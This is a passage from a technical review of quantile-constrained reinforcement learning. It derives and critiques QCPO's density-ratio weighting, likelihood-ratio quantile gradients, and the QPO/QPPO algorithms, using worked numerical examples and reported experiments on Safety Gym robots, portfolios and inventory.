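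Measurements by Tetteh and Fleming include one case that favours the quantile constraint and one that favours the CVaR constraint. They trained their algorithm on a task where a simulated robot drives to a goal past hazards, with a cost limit of 25. With one hazard, the robot stayed within the limit in 90 of 100 episodes and earned a return of 27.9, while its ten worst episodes had an average cost of 40.9. At ε = 0.1 this sample just meets the quantile constraint but fails the CVaR constraint, and a designer concerned with how often the limit is broken would not want to lose such a capable policy. With two hazards, 94 episodes stayed within the limit, but the ten worst had an average cost of 116, so the six that broke the limit must have averaged at least 177. The quantile constraint accepts this policy too, even though its return was slightly negative. Each figure comes from a single training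 run, and with 100 episodes the share of 90% is uncertain by about three percentage points.

They also found that current methods may be unable to meet a CVaR limit. On the standard version of the same task, they tried four ways of strengthening the constraint, including a quantile critic with a CVaR penalty. As the penalties grew, the return fell towards zero, but the average cost of the worst tenth stayed above about 130, more than five times the limit. On the walking and running robots, several methods met the same limit and kept a high return, including ordinary Lagrangian methods that Tetteh and Fleming had trained with a lower limit on the mean. They argue that controlling the tail requires frequent episodes that are both safe and rewarding, which were common on the running tasks but rare among the hazards.

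## The first quantile-constrained algorithm (QCPO, 2022)

Jung and colleagues presented QCPO at NeurIPS in 2022. They wanted to limit the quantile itself while keeping PPO's efficiency, which comes from updating the policy several times per batch and evaluating each action separately. Like PPO-Lag, QCPO uses a policy network, a penalty weight and an advantage for cost. The advantage is the difficult part because it has to measure how much an action raises a quantile of the total cost.

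### Why quantiles do not average

The policy gradient theorem, which lets PPO weight actions by their advantages, does not apply if quantiles replace the expected costs in PPO-Lag's cost advantage. Let q(s) be the u-quantile of the cost from state s onward, with u = 1−ε. The advantage would then be c + γq(s′) − q(s), but the theorem requires q(s) to be the average of c + γq(s′), and it is not.

Suppose the policy chooses between two actions in state s with equal probability. Neither action has an immediate cost, and γ is 1. After the first action the remaining cost has an exponential distribution with mean 1, and after the second an exponential distribution with mean 5. An exponential cost with mean m exceeds x with probability e^(−x/m), so its 0.95-quantile is m ln 20, which gives 3.0 and 15.0 for the two successors. Their average is 9.0. From s, the cost exceeds x with probability

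½e^(−x) + ½e^(−x/5),

which equals 0.05 at x = 11.5. At the averaged value of 9.0, it is still 8.3%. The plain average is too low because almost every episode with a high cost comes from the second action, while the average counts both actions equally.

### Recursions in which the level changes

An exact recursion for quantiles does exist. In the example, 11.5 is the 0.99999-quantile of the successor after the first action and the 0.90-quantile of the successor after the second. These two levels average 0.95.

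*Quantile Markov Decision Processes* (Li, Zhong and Brandeau, 2017) uses this fact in a general method for maximising a quantile of the total reward. Let v(s, u) be the best u-quantile attainable from state s, and suppose an action leads to state sᵢ with probability pᵢ. The recursion assigns each successor its own level uᵢ, subject to Σ pᵢuᵢ ≤ u, and chooses the levels to make the smallest of the values r + v(sᵢ, uᵢ) as large as possible. A successor with level 1 is left out of the comparison. One backward pass through the time steps gives the optimum for every level.

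The agent must then include the current level in its state. In the example, an agent that starts at level 0.95 and lands in the riskier successor continues at 0.90. The level summarises the past, much as the accumulated cost does in the CVaR methods, and determines how cautious the agent should be from then on. Li, Zhong and Brandeau used the method to decide when a patient should start HIV treatment. The method requires finite sets of states and actions and known transition probabilities.

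*Q-learning for Quantile MDPs* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2024) removed the need to know the transition probabilities. Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each state directly from experience. In this version, the algorithm draws a next state from the environment and a random level between 0 and 1, then adds the reward to the discounted value of the next state at that level. The sum is a random draw of the total reward, and the algorithm estimates the u-quantile of such draws. When the agent acts, it subtracts the reward from its current value and divides by γ. Its next level is the lowest one at which the next state's best value reaches that result.

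Hau and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to an optimal policy and test it on problems small enough to store all the values in a table. They point out that every optimal policy for a quantile may depend on the history, so a search limited to policies that use only the current state can miss the best one.

*Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes* (2016) uses another exact method. The probability of reaching a given target is an expectation, so the method maximises it as an expected utility. A binary search then raises or lowers the target until it finds the best quantile.

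All three methods maximise a quantile instead of constraining one. The robots in Jung and colleagues' tasks receive 44 or 60 continuous sensor readings at each step, far too many for a table. QCPO therefore keeps the same level 1−ε in every state and corrects the average with weights.

### The density-ratio weight

The derivation starts from probabilities, which do average. Let F and p with a subscript be the distribution function and the density of the cost from a state onward. After an action with cost c that leads to s′, the total equals q(s) exactly when the remaining cost equals

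y = (q(s) − c)/γ.

By definition, the cost from s stays at or below q(s) with probability u, so averaging over actions and next states gives E[F_{s′}(y)] = u.

Now approximate F_{s′} by a straight line through the point y. At q(s′) the function equals u, so

u ≈ F_{s′}(y) + p_{s′}(y) · (q(s′) − y).

Taking the average and cancelling u leaves E[p_{s′}(y) · (q(s′) − y)] ≈ 0. Since q(s′) − y equals (c + γq(s′) − q(s))/γ, this is a statement about the candidate advantage, with a density as its weight. Jung and colleagues scale the weight to

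μ = p_{s′}(y) / (γ p_s(q(s))),

which has an average of 1 because the density from s is itself an average of the densities from the successors. The result is their Theorem 1, an approximate recursion:

q(s) ≈ E[μ · (c + γq(s′))].

The weight is large for an action that is likely to bring the total cost close to q(s), because such actions determine where the quantile lies. Actions that almost never bring the total near q(s) have little effect on the quantile.

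In the example, y is 11.5 for both actions. The density there is 0.00001 after the first action and 0.02 after the second, so the weights are about 0.001 and 1.999. The weighted average is

½ · (0.001 · 3.0 + 1.999 · 15.0) ≈ 15.0.

The true value is 11.5, so the weighted recursion is 30% too high, whereas the plain average was 22% too low. The weights correctly emphasize the second action, but they don't account for how the first action dilutes its risk. Only half the episodes take the second action, so the relevant level after it is 0.90, not 0.95.

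An error in this direction is typical because the density of a cost usually decreases in the tail. Where the density decreases, the distribution function bends downward and lies below its tangent. The tangent at y therefore overestimates F_{s′} at q(s′), so u is at most F_{s′}(y) + p_{s′}(y)(q(s′) − y). Averaging as before gives q(s) ≤ E[μ(c + γq(s′))]. Whenever each successor's density decreases between y and q(s′), the weighted recursion gives a value at or above the true quantile, and repeating it over many steps cannot produce an underestimate.

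### The additional cost

A weighted average is still not an expected sum under the policy. If transitions are deterministic, the weights can be included in the policy, so q(s₀) is approximately the expected total cost under a distorted policy that chooses each action with probability π(a | s) · μ. But the distortion depends on π in a complicated way, and Jung and colleagues found its gradient too unwieldy to use.

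They move the weight into the cost instead. Because μ(c + γq(s′)) equals c + γq(s′) plus a remainder, they define the remainder as an additional cost,

c̃ = (μ − 1) · (c + γq(s′)),

and obtain, as Theorem 2,

q(s₀) ≈ E[Σₜ γᵗ (c(sₜ, aₜ) + c̃(sₜ, aₜ))].

This has the form that policy gradients require, except that c̃ still changes with the policy. Theorem 3 avoids this by freezing c̃ at its value under the old policy, which collected the latest batch. PPO keeps the new policy close to the old one, so the hope is that the frozen value stays nearly correct. The frozen c̃ is then an additional cost at each step, and the advantage for the quantile becomes c + c̃ + γq(s′) − q(s).

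Jung and colleagues state Theorems 2 and 3 for deterministic transitions, but only the version with a distorted policy needs this assumption. Without it, the weights would distort the environment's transitions as well as the policy. With random transitions, Theorem 2 still follows from Theorem 1 by the same argument if one averages the additional cost over the possible next states.

### How small is the error?

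The error bounds depend on two constants. R is a bound on how much the quantile can shift in one step, and on how far apart the relevant levels of neighbouring states lie when measured in cost. The second constant, written ω here to keep it apart from the permitted violation probability, measures smoothness. The average slope of the distribution function between the quantile and any point within R of it must lie between 1/(1+ω) and 1/(1−ω) times the density at the quantile, with ω below ½. Theorem 1 then bounds the error of one step by ωR/(1−ω), and Theorem 2 bounds the error over the whole episode by

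ωR / ((1−ω)(1−γ)).

With ω = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this is about 11R. If R were 1, the estimate could be off by 11 when the cost limit is 15.

Jung and colleagues write that the smoothness assumption holds when the distribution has no point masses, but that condition is not enough. For an exponential cost with mean m, R can be at most 0.19m when ω = 0.1. The error bound is then about 2.2m, compared with a 0.95-quantile of 3.0m. The bound is much tighter if neighbouring states are much more alike. With ω = 0.01, R can be at most 0.02m, and the error is at most 0.02m. The theorem is therefore informative when risk changes gradually from step to step, but nearly uninformative when a single action can change it a lot.

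The theorem does not apply to the two-exponential example. The 0.99999-quantile of the cost is 11.5 after the first action and 54 from s, so R would have to be at least 42. Over that distance, the average slope is 12% of the density at the quantile, but the assumption requires at least two thirds. The proof of Theorem 1 also needs a slightly stronger assumption than Jung and colleagues make. The proof compares the average slope with the density at y, whereas the assumption concerns the density at the quantile, so the density would have to vary little over the whole range.

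Freezing the additional cost requires a third assumption, which is the most doubtful. It is that c̃ differs between any two policies by at most a constant times their largest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL divergence measures the difference between two probability distributions, and when the probabilities change by a small amount h, it is of order h². Moving from one policy to another in n equal steps can therefore change c̃ by at most order 1/n² per step and order 1/n in total, which goes to zero as n grows. So for policies that vary smoothly, the assumption implies that c̃ does not depend on the policy.

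Jung and colleagues describe the assumption as basically continuity. Continuity is plausible, but it is much weaker than the assumption. In the example, raising the second action's probability from 0.50 to 0.51 lowers its additional cost from 15.0 to 14.4, even though the KL divergence between the two policies is only 0.0002.

### The improvement condition

Theorem 4 asks whether an update improves the real objective, the Lagrangian E[R] − λ(q(s₀) − d), where R stands for the return as before. The update maximises an estimate of that objective, built from the advantages of the old policy, minus a penalty for moving away from that policy. Jung and colleagues prove that

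real improvement ≥ estimated improvement − C₁ · KL − C₂ · ω/(1−ω),

where KL is the largest divergence between the old and new policy in any state. The constant in the last term is C₂ = λR(2−γ)/(1−γ)², with R again the bound on quantile shifts.

Schulman and colleagues proved the corresponding inequality for expected return in 2015, without the last term. In their case, a small enough step in the right direction always raises the return, because the estimated gain shrinks in proportion to the step and the penalty shrinks with its square. The last term in Theorem 4 does not shrink with the step. With γ = 0.99 and ω = 0.1 it is about 1,120 λR, and an update with a smaller estimated gain has no guarantee of improvement. Estimated gains usually become small late in training, so the guarantee is weakest then.

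The middle term relies on the assumption about c̃. If c̃ changes in proportion to the step, as in the example, the error from holding it fixed is of the same order as the gain, and smaller steps no longer help. In practice, QCPO also replaces the KL penalty with PPO's clipping, so Theorem 4 does not describe the actual update and serves more as motivation for the algorithm than as support for it.

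### The advantage that QCPO uses

The implementation departs from Theorem 3 in a way that turns out to matter. Instead of μ(c + γq(s′)) − q(s), which is the advantage with the frozen additional cost, QCPO uses

μ · (c + γq(s′) − q(s)).

Jung and colleagues justify the change by showing that the two expressions have the same average under the old policy. But the expressions differ by (μ−1)q(s), which varies with the action and so is not a baseline. They therefore give different policy gradients.

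The implemented form is better founded than the other. If γ = 1 and an action has no immediate cost and leaves the quantile unchanged, so that q(s′) = q(s), then slightly changing the action's probability has no first-order effect on the quantile, and its advantage should be zero. The implemented advantage is zero, but the other is (μ−1)q(s), which can be a large reward or penalty. More generally, the further F_{s′}(y) falls below u, the more an action raises the quantile. By the straight-line approximation, this shortfall is p_{s′}(y)(q(s′) − y), which is proportional to the implemented advantage.

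Jung and colleagues also changed the weights. They found that the density ratio μ varied too much in practice, so they limited its logarithm to between −0.5 and 0.5 and used 1 plus the result as the weight. Each weight therefore lies between 0.5 and 1.5.

The example shows how each choice affects the gradient. Let w be the probability of the second action. The 0.95-quantile from s is very nearly 5 ln(20w), which has a slope of 10 at w = ½. A policy gradient estimates this slope as the difference between the two actions' advantages.

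| Method | 0.95-quantile from s | Slope in w |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 11.5 | 10.0 |
| Plain average of the successors' quantiles | 9.0 | 12.0 |
| Weights μ, frozen additional cost | 15.0 | 29.9 |
| Weights μ, implemented advantage | 15.0 | 6.9 |
| Clipped weights, implemented advantage | 12.0 | 9.5 |

The frozen additional cost triples the slope. A smaller penalty weight would cancel this error if the factor were the same in every state, but it depends on the policy and on the costs that follow. The clipped version comes close to the exact slope. This is partly luck, because the limits of 0.5 and 1.5 don't come from the derivation, and different costs would change how close it comes.

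In the paper's appendix, the implementation's density ratio uses the next state's density in both the numerator and the denominator, but the theory puts the current state's density in the denominator. If the appendix is not a misprint, the ratio is exactly 1 in the example, and QCPO uses the plain difference of quantiles.

### Learning the quantiles and the tail

QCPO needs q(s) for every state it visits, and it learns this with quantile regression, as the quantile critics for CVaR do. Koenker and Bassett introduced the method in 1978. For a prediction z of the cost C, its loss function, the pinball loss, is

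ℓ(C − z) = max{u(C − z), −(1−u)(C − z)}.

For a continuous cost, the slope of the expected loss in z is (1−u) Pr(C < z) − u Pr(C > z) = Pr(C < z) − u, which is zero when z is the u-quantile. For discrete costs, more than one value of z can minimize the loss. If C is 0 with probability 0.95 and 50 otherwise, every z between 0 and 50 minimizes the loss at u = 0.95. Hau and colleagues handle such cases by running the regression at a slightly lower or higher level, which gives a lower or upper bound on the quantile.

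The quantile network in QCPO has 25 outputs for each state, at levels from 0.02 to 0.98 in steps of 0.04. Its loss compares every output for the current state with every output for the next state, giving 625 pairs, and is rounded at zero error to smooth the gradient. Comparing all pairs lets a level in one state correspond to a different level in the next, as in the exact recursions. A second loss pulls the average of the 25 outputs towards the cost that the agent actually incurred. Because the estimate of q(s) comes from this network rather than from the weighted recursion, it doesn't inherit the recursion's overestimate. QCPO uses the recursion only to decide how much each action contributed.

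The weight μ also requires a density, which 25 quantiles don't supply. Jung and colleagues assume that the tail has the Weibull form

Pr(C > x) = exp(−(x/β)^α),

where two further networks give α and β for each state. With α = 1 this is an exponential distribution with mean β. A smaller α gives a heavier tail, and α = 2 makes the exponent quadratic, as in a Gaussian. The u-quantile of this distribution is β(−ln(1−u))^(1/α), and its logarithm,

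ln β + (1/α) · ln(−ln(1−u)),

is a straight line in the last factor. QCPO fits that line by least squares to the eight highest quantile outputs, which cover the levels from 0.70 to 0.98.

The choice of a Weibull distribution is motivated by large deviations theory, which shows that for averages over many steps, the probability of an extreme value x falls exponentially at a rate given by some function of x. Jung and colleagues couldn't derive that function for the cumulative cost, so they assumed it to be a power of x. The theory suggests an exponential form, but the Weibull distribution is a modelling choice. It is more flexible than WCSAC's Gaussian because its rate of decay can be fitted to the data.

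### The penalty weight and the settings

The penalty weight follows the same rule as in PPO-Lag, with a quantile in place of the mean:

λ ← max{λ + 0.1 · (q̂ − d), 0}.

Here q̂ is the (1−ε)-quantile of the measured costs of 100 completed episodes, not the network's estimate. Because the rule uses measured costs, errors in the advantages don't make λ settle at a value that gives the wrong quantile. They do affect which actions the agent gives up to meet the limit, and so how much reward it loses. The overestimate in the weighted recursion is therefore no reason to expect QCPO to stay far below the limit once λ has settled.

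Like WCSAC's safety critic, the quantile network still predicts discounted cost from the current state onward, while the λ update uses the sum of costs over a whole episode. If the 100 episodes are the latest ones, as in the paper's plots, they come from the last eight or nine batches, so the update also depends partly on policies the agent no longer uses.

Training lasts 5 million steps, or 5,000 episodes, with a learning rate of 0.0001 for all networks. The networks share a recurrent layer, which has a memory and receives the previous action, reward and cost at each step. The policy can therefore, in principle, take into account the cost so far as well as the current sensor readings.

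### Experiments

Jung and colleagues tested QCPO on four tasks built with Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments for safe reinforcement learning. In each task, a robot on a small square field earns rewards for moving toward a goal and for reaching it, and then receives a new goal. The permitted violation probability was 0.1 or 0.2. They trained each algorithm with ten random seeds and measured the violation probability over the latest 100 episodes. If the true probability is 0.1, an estimate from 100 episodes of a single run has a standard error of 0.03.

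| Task | Obstacles | Next goal | PPO-Lag's violation probability | WCSAC meets the target | QCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleButtonEnv | Three hazards and the other button | The other button | about 0.35 | Yes | Near the target |
| DynamicEnv | Three hazards | Random position | about 0.35 | No | Near the target |
| GremlinEnv | Five hazards and three moving cubes | Random position | about 0.30 | No | Near the target |
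| DynamicButtonEnv | Five other buttons | Random button | about 0.30 | No | Near the target |

The first three tasks are those in the main part of the paper. In two of them, the next goal appears at random, although the theory assumes deterministic transitions. The starting state is also random in all four tasks, while the theory concerns the quantile from one fixed starting state. QCPO still stayed near its target. The rule for λ helps because it uses the measured quantile, which includes every source of randomness, even those the theory leaves out.

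PPO-Lag kept the mean cost near the limit of 15, as intended. It earned the highest return on the first three tasks, as expected given that it broke the limit most often. On SimpleButtonEnv, where both QCPO and WCSAC met the target, QCPO earned more than WCSAC at the same ε. Jung and colleagues attribute this to WCSAC's stricter CVaR constraint, which leaves part of the permitted violation probability unused. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint, because WCSAC builds on SAC and QCPO builds on PPO. The base algorithm can also affect the return. On DynamicButtonEnv, WCSAC earned more than even PPO-Lag, which Jung and colleagues attribute to SAC being the stronger method.

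The CVaR constraint is stricter than the quantile constraint, so WCSAC must have failed because its estimate of CVaR was wrong or because training did not enforce the limit. Jung and colleagues tested this on DynamicEnv by replacing WCSAC's Gaussian tail with a Weibull tail, and WCSAC then met both targets. On that task, at least, the earlier failure came from the tail model rather than the type of constraint.

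The experiments provide less evidence about the central idea, the weight μ. Jung and colleagues did not run QCPO without the weight, nor did they run PPO-Lag with its usual cost advantage and a λ that follows the measured quantile. Both variants would also raise the penalty on cost until the violation rate fell, so they might well have reached the same targets. A better gradient should give a higher return at the same violation rate, but no experiment in the paper tests this. Li, Ruan and Geng later ran QCPO as a baseline for TQPO.

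Jung and colleagues also varied ε on SimpleButtonEnv and DynamicEnv. QCPO met its target at all five values (0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02), but only after an initial period in which it exceeded the permitted rate, so the constraint holds for the trained policy but not throughout training. The initial period seemed to be longer at 0.05 and 0.02. With ε = 0.02, the measured quantile depends on the two or three highest-cost episodes in a hundred.

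## Estimating a quantile's gradient from sampled episodes

QCPO computes its gradient with an approximate recursion over states, whose error grows when a single action can change the risk a lot. Treating each episode as a whole avoids the recursion. The probability that C stays below a fixed threshold is an expectation, so the log-probability formula gives its gradient exactly, and the quantile's gradient follows from a short calculation.

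### The formula and its sign

Write F(x; θ) for Pr(C ≤ x) under the policy with parameters θ, f(x; θ) for the density of C, and q(θ) for the (1−ε)-quantile. If F is smooth and f is positive at the quantile, then for every θ

F(q(θ); θ) = 1 − ε.

A change in θ affects the left-hand side in two ways. It changes the distribution, and it moves the point at which one evaluates F. The right-hand side is constant, so the two effects cancel: f · ∇q + ∇F = 0. Therefore

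∇q = −∇F(x; θ) / f(x; θ)  at x = q(θ).

A quantile in a thin tail is very sensitive to the policy. Suppose a small change in the policy moves an extra 0.001 of probability above q. To bring the share above it back to ε, q has to rise by 0.1 if the density there is 0.01 per unit of cost, but by 1 if the density is only 0.001.

For the numerator, let 1{C ≤ x} be 1 if C is at most x and 0 otherwise, and let S be the sum of ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) over the episode. F is the expectation of the indicator, so the log-probability formula with x fixed gives

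∇F(x; θ) = E[1{C ≤ x} · S].

S has an average of zero, as one can see by setting G = 1 in that formula, since the expectation of a constant has no gradient. The indicators of C ≤ x and C > x add up to 1, so their products with S have opposite averages, and

∇q = E[1{C > q} · S] / f(q).

To increase the Lagrangian E[R] − λ(q − d), the policy must then move in the direction

E[(R − (λ/f(q)) · 1{C > q}) · S].

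The penalty applies to episodes that cost more than q and makes their actions less likely. A bonus of the same size for all the other episodes would have the same average effect. Penalizing those other episodes instead would make high-cost episodes more likely, and a larger λ would only make the policy worse. Li and colleagues' printed equations for TQPO contain this error, which starts where they differentiate the probability that C is at least q as if it were F.

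Penalising episodes with C > q also gives a less noisy estimate than rewarding those with C ≤ q. At ε = 0.05, 5% of episodes have C > q and 95% have C ≤ q. If S is about equally large in both groups, the mean square of the estimate is 19 times as large with the indicator of C ≤ q as with the indicator of C > q. Subtracting ε from the latter as a baseline gives episodes with C > q a weight of 0.95 and the others −0.05, which reduces the noise slightly further.

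An exponential cost with mean m provides a check. Its 0.95-quantile is m ln 20 ≈ 2.996m, so the derivative with respect to m should be 2.996. The probability of exceeding a fixed x is e^(−x/m), and its derivative in m is (x/m²)e^(−x/m), which equals 0.05 · 2.996/m at the quantile. Dividing by the density there, 0.05/m, gives 2.996. Reversing the indicator without changing the sign would give −2.996, and a method meant to lower the quantile would raise it.

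The formula also gives the exact slope in the example with two exponential successors, where QCPO's weightings gave between 6.9 and 29.9. The cost exceeds the quantile of 11.5 with probability 0.1 after the second action and almost never after the first. Making the second action more likely therefore raises the violation probability at a rate of 0.1. Dividing this rate by the density at the quantile, 0.01, gives a slope of 10.0.

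### What the simulation methods need to know

Operations researchers studied quantile gradients, mainly for finance and queueing, well before reinforcement learning researchers did. The earlier methods differ in what the user must know about the system.

Perturbation analysis uses a simulation whose output is an explicit function of the parameter and some random numbers. It keeps the random numbers fixed and differentiates the output with respect to the parameter, which gives a pathwise derivative for each run. Hong (2009), in *Estimating Quantile Sensitivities*, proved that the derivative of the quantile is the average pathwise derivative among runs whose output equals the quantile. For the exponential cost, a simulation can draw a uniform number U between 0 and 1 and set C = −m ln U. The pathwise derivative is −ln U, or C/m, which is again 2.996 at C = 2.996m. This formula no longer contains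 the density, but a run lands exactly on the quantile with probability zero.

The obvious estimate sorts the n runs by output and takes the pathwise derivative of the run at the sample quantile. Hong showed that the expected value of this estimate converges to the right answer, but the estimate itself does not. In his example, the output is θX₁ + X₂, where X₁ and X₂ are independent standard normal variables. At θ = 1, the derivative of the 0.95-quantile is 1.16, but the estimate's standard deviation stays at 0.71 however many runs are added. This is because the pathwise derivative is X₁, which can differ between runs with the same output. Hong therefore divides the runs into batches, computes the estimate in each and averages the results. Jiang and Fu (2015) later derived these estimators more directly, with simpler proofs, in *On Estimating Quantile Sensitivities via Infinitesimal Perturbation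 Analysis*.

Liu and Hong (2009), in *Kernel Estimation of Quantile Sensitivities*, instead average the pathwise derivatives of all runs, giving less weight to runs whose outputs are further from the sample quantile. A narrower window of outputs reduces bias but contains fewer runs. With 1,000 runs, a density of 0.01 and a window one unit wide, only about ten runs fall in the window. At best, the kernel method's error shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/5), where n is the number of runs, compared with n^(−1/3) for batching and n^(−1/2) for an ordinary average. Making the error ten times smaller therefore takes about 316 times as many runs with the kernel method, 1,000 times as many with batching and 100 times as many for an ordinary average.

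CVaR's gradient is easier to estimate. Hong and Liu (2009), in *Simulating Sensitivities of Conditional Value at Risk*, also wrote it as a conditional expectation. For a continuous cost, the condition is that the cost falls in the worst ε fraction of outcomes. This happens in 5% of runs at ε = 0.05, so the estimator doesn't need a window around the quantile.

The batching and kernel methods both need pathwise derivatives, which are usually unavailable in a robot task because the learner can't differentiate through an environment it only observes. Even with the simulator's source code, the derivative would be of little use when the cost counts contacts with obstacles. With the random numbers fixed, a tiny change in θ almost never changes the number of contacts, so the pathwise derivative is zero in almost every run. The cost distribution changes only through rare jumps in this count, which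 Hong's assumptions exclude.

Likelihood-ratio methods differentiate probabilities instead of outputs, so they work even when the output jumps. The plain version gives the numerator, E[1{C > q} · S], using only the policy's own log-probabilities. It can't give the density in the same way, because the density is the derivative of F with respect to x, which is not a parameter of the policy. The indicator of C ≤ x also has zero slope everywhere except at its jump. Glynn, Peng and co-authors used a generalized likelihood-ratio method in 2021 to estimate gradients for distortion risk measures, a family that includes quantiles and CVaR. According to *Quantile-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning using Two-Timescale Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Jiang, Hu and Peng, 2023), this method would need formulas for the transitions and rewards, which a reinforcement learning agent doesn't have.

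Simultaneous perturbation, which Spall introduced in 1992, shifts all parameters at once by small random amounts, then by the same amounts in the opposite direction, and compares the two resulting quantiles. It requires no other knowledge. A neural network has so many parameters that a single comparison gives little information about any one of them. On a small test problem, Jiang and colleagues found that the method barely learned at their own algorithm's learning rate and improved slowly at a rate 50 times larger.

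### Quantile-based policy optimization

Jiang, Hu and Peng (2022), in *Quantile-Based Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning*, combined the likelihood-ratio numerator with a running estimate of the quantile. Their algorithm, QPO, maximises the u-quantile of the return R. A typical u is 0.1, so the aim is to make the poor outcomes less poor. In the form that the 2023 paper gives, two updates follow each episode:

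q ← q + η₁ (u − 1{R ≤ q}),
θ ← θ − η₂ · 1{R ≤ q} · S.

At u = 0.1, an episode with a return above q raises q by 0.1η₁, and any other episode lowers it by 0.9η₁. These changes balance when one episode in ten has a return at or below q. Chow and colleagues adjust ν similarly in their CVaR algorithm. The second update uses only the poor episodes, those with returns at or below q, and makes their actions less likely. If cost is negative return, these are the high-cost episodes, so the sign agrees with the derivation above. A projection keeps θ within a bounded set, and η₂ shrinks faster than η₁ so that q can track the changing policy.

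Computing the quantile before each gradient step would require many episodes per step. The running estimate carries over information from earlier policies, so it is slightly out of date. As Jiang and colleagues point out, the gradient of a quantile depends on the true quantile, so a single episode can't give an unbiased estimate. The resulting error is fairly harmless, because E[1{C > x} · S]/f(x) is the exact gradient of whichever quantile x is. If q has drifted to the 0.93-quantile of the cost, the policy update points, on average, in the right direction for lowering that quantile.

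*Quantile Reinforcement Learning* (2016) had already paired a fast and a slow update for a quantile objective, using a form of Q-learning. Its algorithm searches for a deterministic policy, whereas QPO trains a neural network that outputs action probabilities.

The density can be left out because it is a positive factor, which doesn't change a gradient's direction. The 2022 paper derives the updates without it, but its practical version works with batches and divides by an estimate of the density "to speed up searching". The estimate is the average slope, at q, of sigmoids (smooth steps) centred on each return. A sigmoid's slope is 0.25 at its centre and below 0.02 four units away, so the estimate depends on how many returns lie within about four units of q. If returns are spread over thousands of units, hardly any are that close, and the algorithm may divide by a number near zero. If returns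 differ only by hundredths, the estimate is always about 0.25, whatever the true density. The 2023 version drops the division.

Plain QPO updates the policy at most once per episode, and at u = 0.1 about nine episodes in ten leave it unchanged. The variant QPPO uses PPO's probability ratios and clipping to learn more from each episode. In 2023, Jiang and colleagues also trained it on shortened copies of each episode. For an episode of T steps, QPPO keeps a running estimate of the quantile of the return over the first t steps, for each t from T₀ to T, and makes one update for each t. A baseline network predicts the indicator to reduce noise.

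The shortened episodes change the objective, since the updates now raise the average of these quantiles instead of the last one alone. For rewards of size at most r_max and a discount factor γ, Jiang and colleagues bound the loss in the final quantile by

(2/(T − T₀ + 1)) · γ^(T₀)/(1−γ)² · r_max.

With γ = 0.99, T = 1,000 and T₀ = 900, the bound is 0.023 r_max, which is negligible. With T = 100 and T₀ = 50, it is 237 r_max, which is uninformative because no return can exceed 63 r_max.

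### Results of QPO and QPPO

In the clearest test, every policy has an expected return of zero, so the mean can't guide learning. At each of 20 steps the agent picks 1, 4 or 9, and its reward is then uniform between minus and plus that number. Always picking 1 is the best policy for a low quantile. Without discounting, it gives a 0.25-quantile of about −1.7, compared with about −10 for random picks. Over five runs, QPO and QPPO learned to pick the smallest number, while PPO and the older policy-gradient method REINFORCE learned nothing.

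In a simulated portfolio task, the agent divided its money among three or five assets over 100 steps, and the assets with higher expected returns were more volatile. PPO put everything into the asset with the highest expected return, and its 0.1-quantile fell during training. QPPO held assets whose prices move in opposite directions, so gains on one offset losses on another. Its 0.1-quantile was much better than PPO's, and its average was slightly lower.

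For a shop that reorders stock over 50 steps, Jiang and colleagues tested each trained policy in 1,000 simulations:

| Customer demand | 0.1-quantile of profit, PPO | 0.1-quantile of profit, QPPO | Mean profit, PPO | Mean profit, QPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 105.93 | 109.45 | 131.55 | 130.81 |
| With random jumps | 136.71 | 155.28 | 166.44 | 165.50 |
| Periodic | 142.40 | 148.56 | 160.49 | 158.81 |

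With jumps in demand, QPPO raised the quantile by 14% and lowered the mean by 0.6%. Under uniform demand, the quantile rose by only 3%. On a longer supply chain, QPPO beat PPO on both measures. Since PPO maximises the mean, QPPO's higher mean suggests a problem in PPO's training, and Jiang and colleagues report that PPO deteriorated in the later stage.

The 2022 experiments included trading with real Dow Jones 30 stock prices. QPPO improved faster than QPO at first but finished slightly behind. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the baseline network introduced a bias. But a baseline that depends only on the state does not bias the plain policy gradient, so the clipping may be responsible instead.

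All these experiments maximise a quantile of the reward, with no separate cost, limit or penalty weight, so they don't show how the estimator behaves when its gradient is weighed against a reward gradient. Li and colleagues combined the two in TQPO.

### What happens without the density

If the quantile is the whole objective, the density multiplies the whole gradient, and leaving it out changes only the length of each step. In a constrained problem it multiplies one of two terms. Without the density, the policy moves along

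∇E[R] − λ · E[1{C > q} · S] = ∇E[R] − λ f(q) ∇q.

A penalty weight of λ in this update has the same effect as a weight of λf(q) in the Lagrangian, because the update penalizes the probability of violation instead of the quantile. At a density of 0.01, for example, a weight of 100 subtracts one unit of reward for each unit increase in the quantile.

Training can stop at the same policies with or without the density. When the limit binds, training stops changing the policy where q = d and the two terms of the policy update cancel. If a policy meets these conditions in the exact method with λ = 1, and its density at the quantile is 0.01, it meets them in the simplified method with λ = 100. The conversion works in both directions as long as the density f is positive. When the limit doesn't bind, λ is zero and the density has no effect.

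This equivalence holds only if λ can adjust. At a fixed λ, the two methods generally stop at different policies, because the density f varies with the policy and so changes the effective weight on the constraint. The density can also affect whether training approaches a stationary point or moves away from it, because the simplified update is generally not the gradient of any function of θ.

The speed of learning also changes. If the mean of an exponentially distributed cost falls from 50 to 5 during training, its 0.95-quantile falls from 150 to 15, and the density at the quantile rises from 0.001 to 0.01. With λ at 100, the effective weight on the quantile rises from 0.1 to 1, so the penalty is weakest when costs are highest. λ has to grow large to have much effect early on, and if it is still large when costs come down, the same λ acts ten times as strongly. This can make a policy too cautious.

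Dividing by an estimated density would correct the scale but add noise. A batch of 12 episodes, the size that Jung and colleagues use, often has only one cost near the 0.95-quantile, the one that defines it. The density estimate can then be far too small, and dividing by it makes the update far too large. Without the division, no episode's penalty exceeds λ.

Once q equals d, the simplified update is almost the same as the one that Chow and colleagues use for a chance constraint, because both penalise episodes that exceed d. But here the threshold moves with the policy. Early in training, when every episode may cost more than 15, a threshold at the current quantile still singles out the worst 5%, which a fixed one can't do. The moving threshold is a disadvantage later, if the worst 5% of episodes cost only 8 or more. The policy is then well within its limit, but the update keeps penalising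 those episodes until λ falls to zero, which a threshold fixed at 15 would not do.

### Costs that are whole numbers

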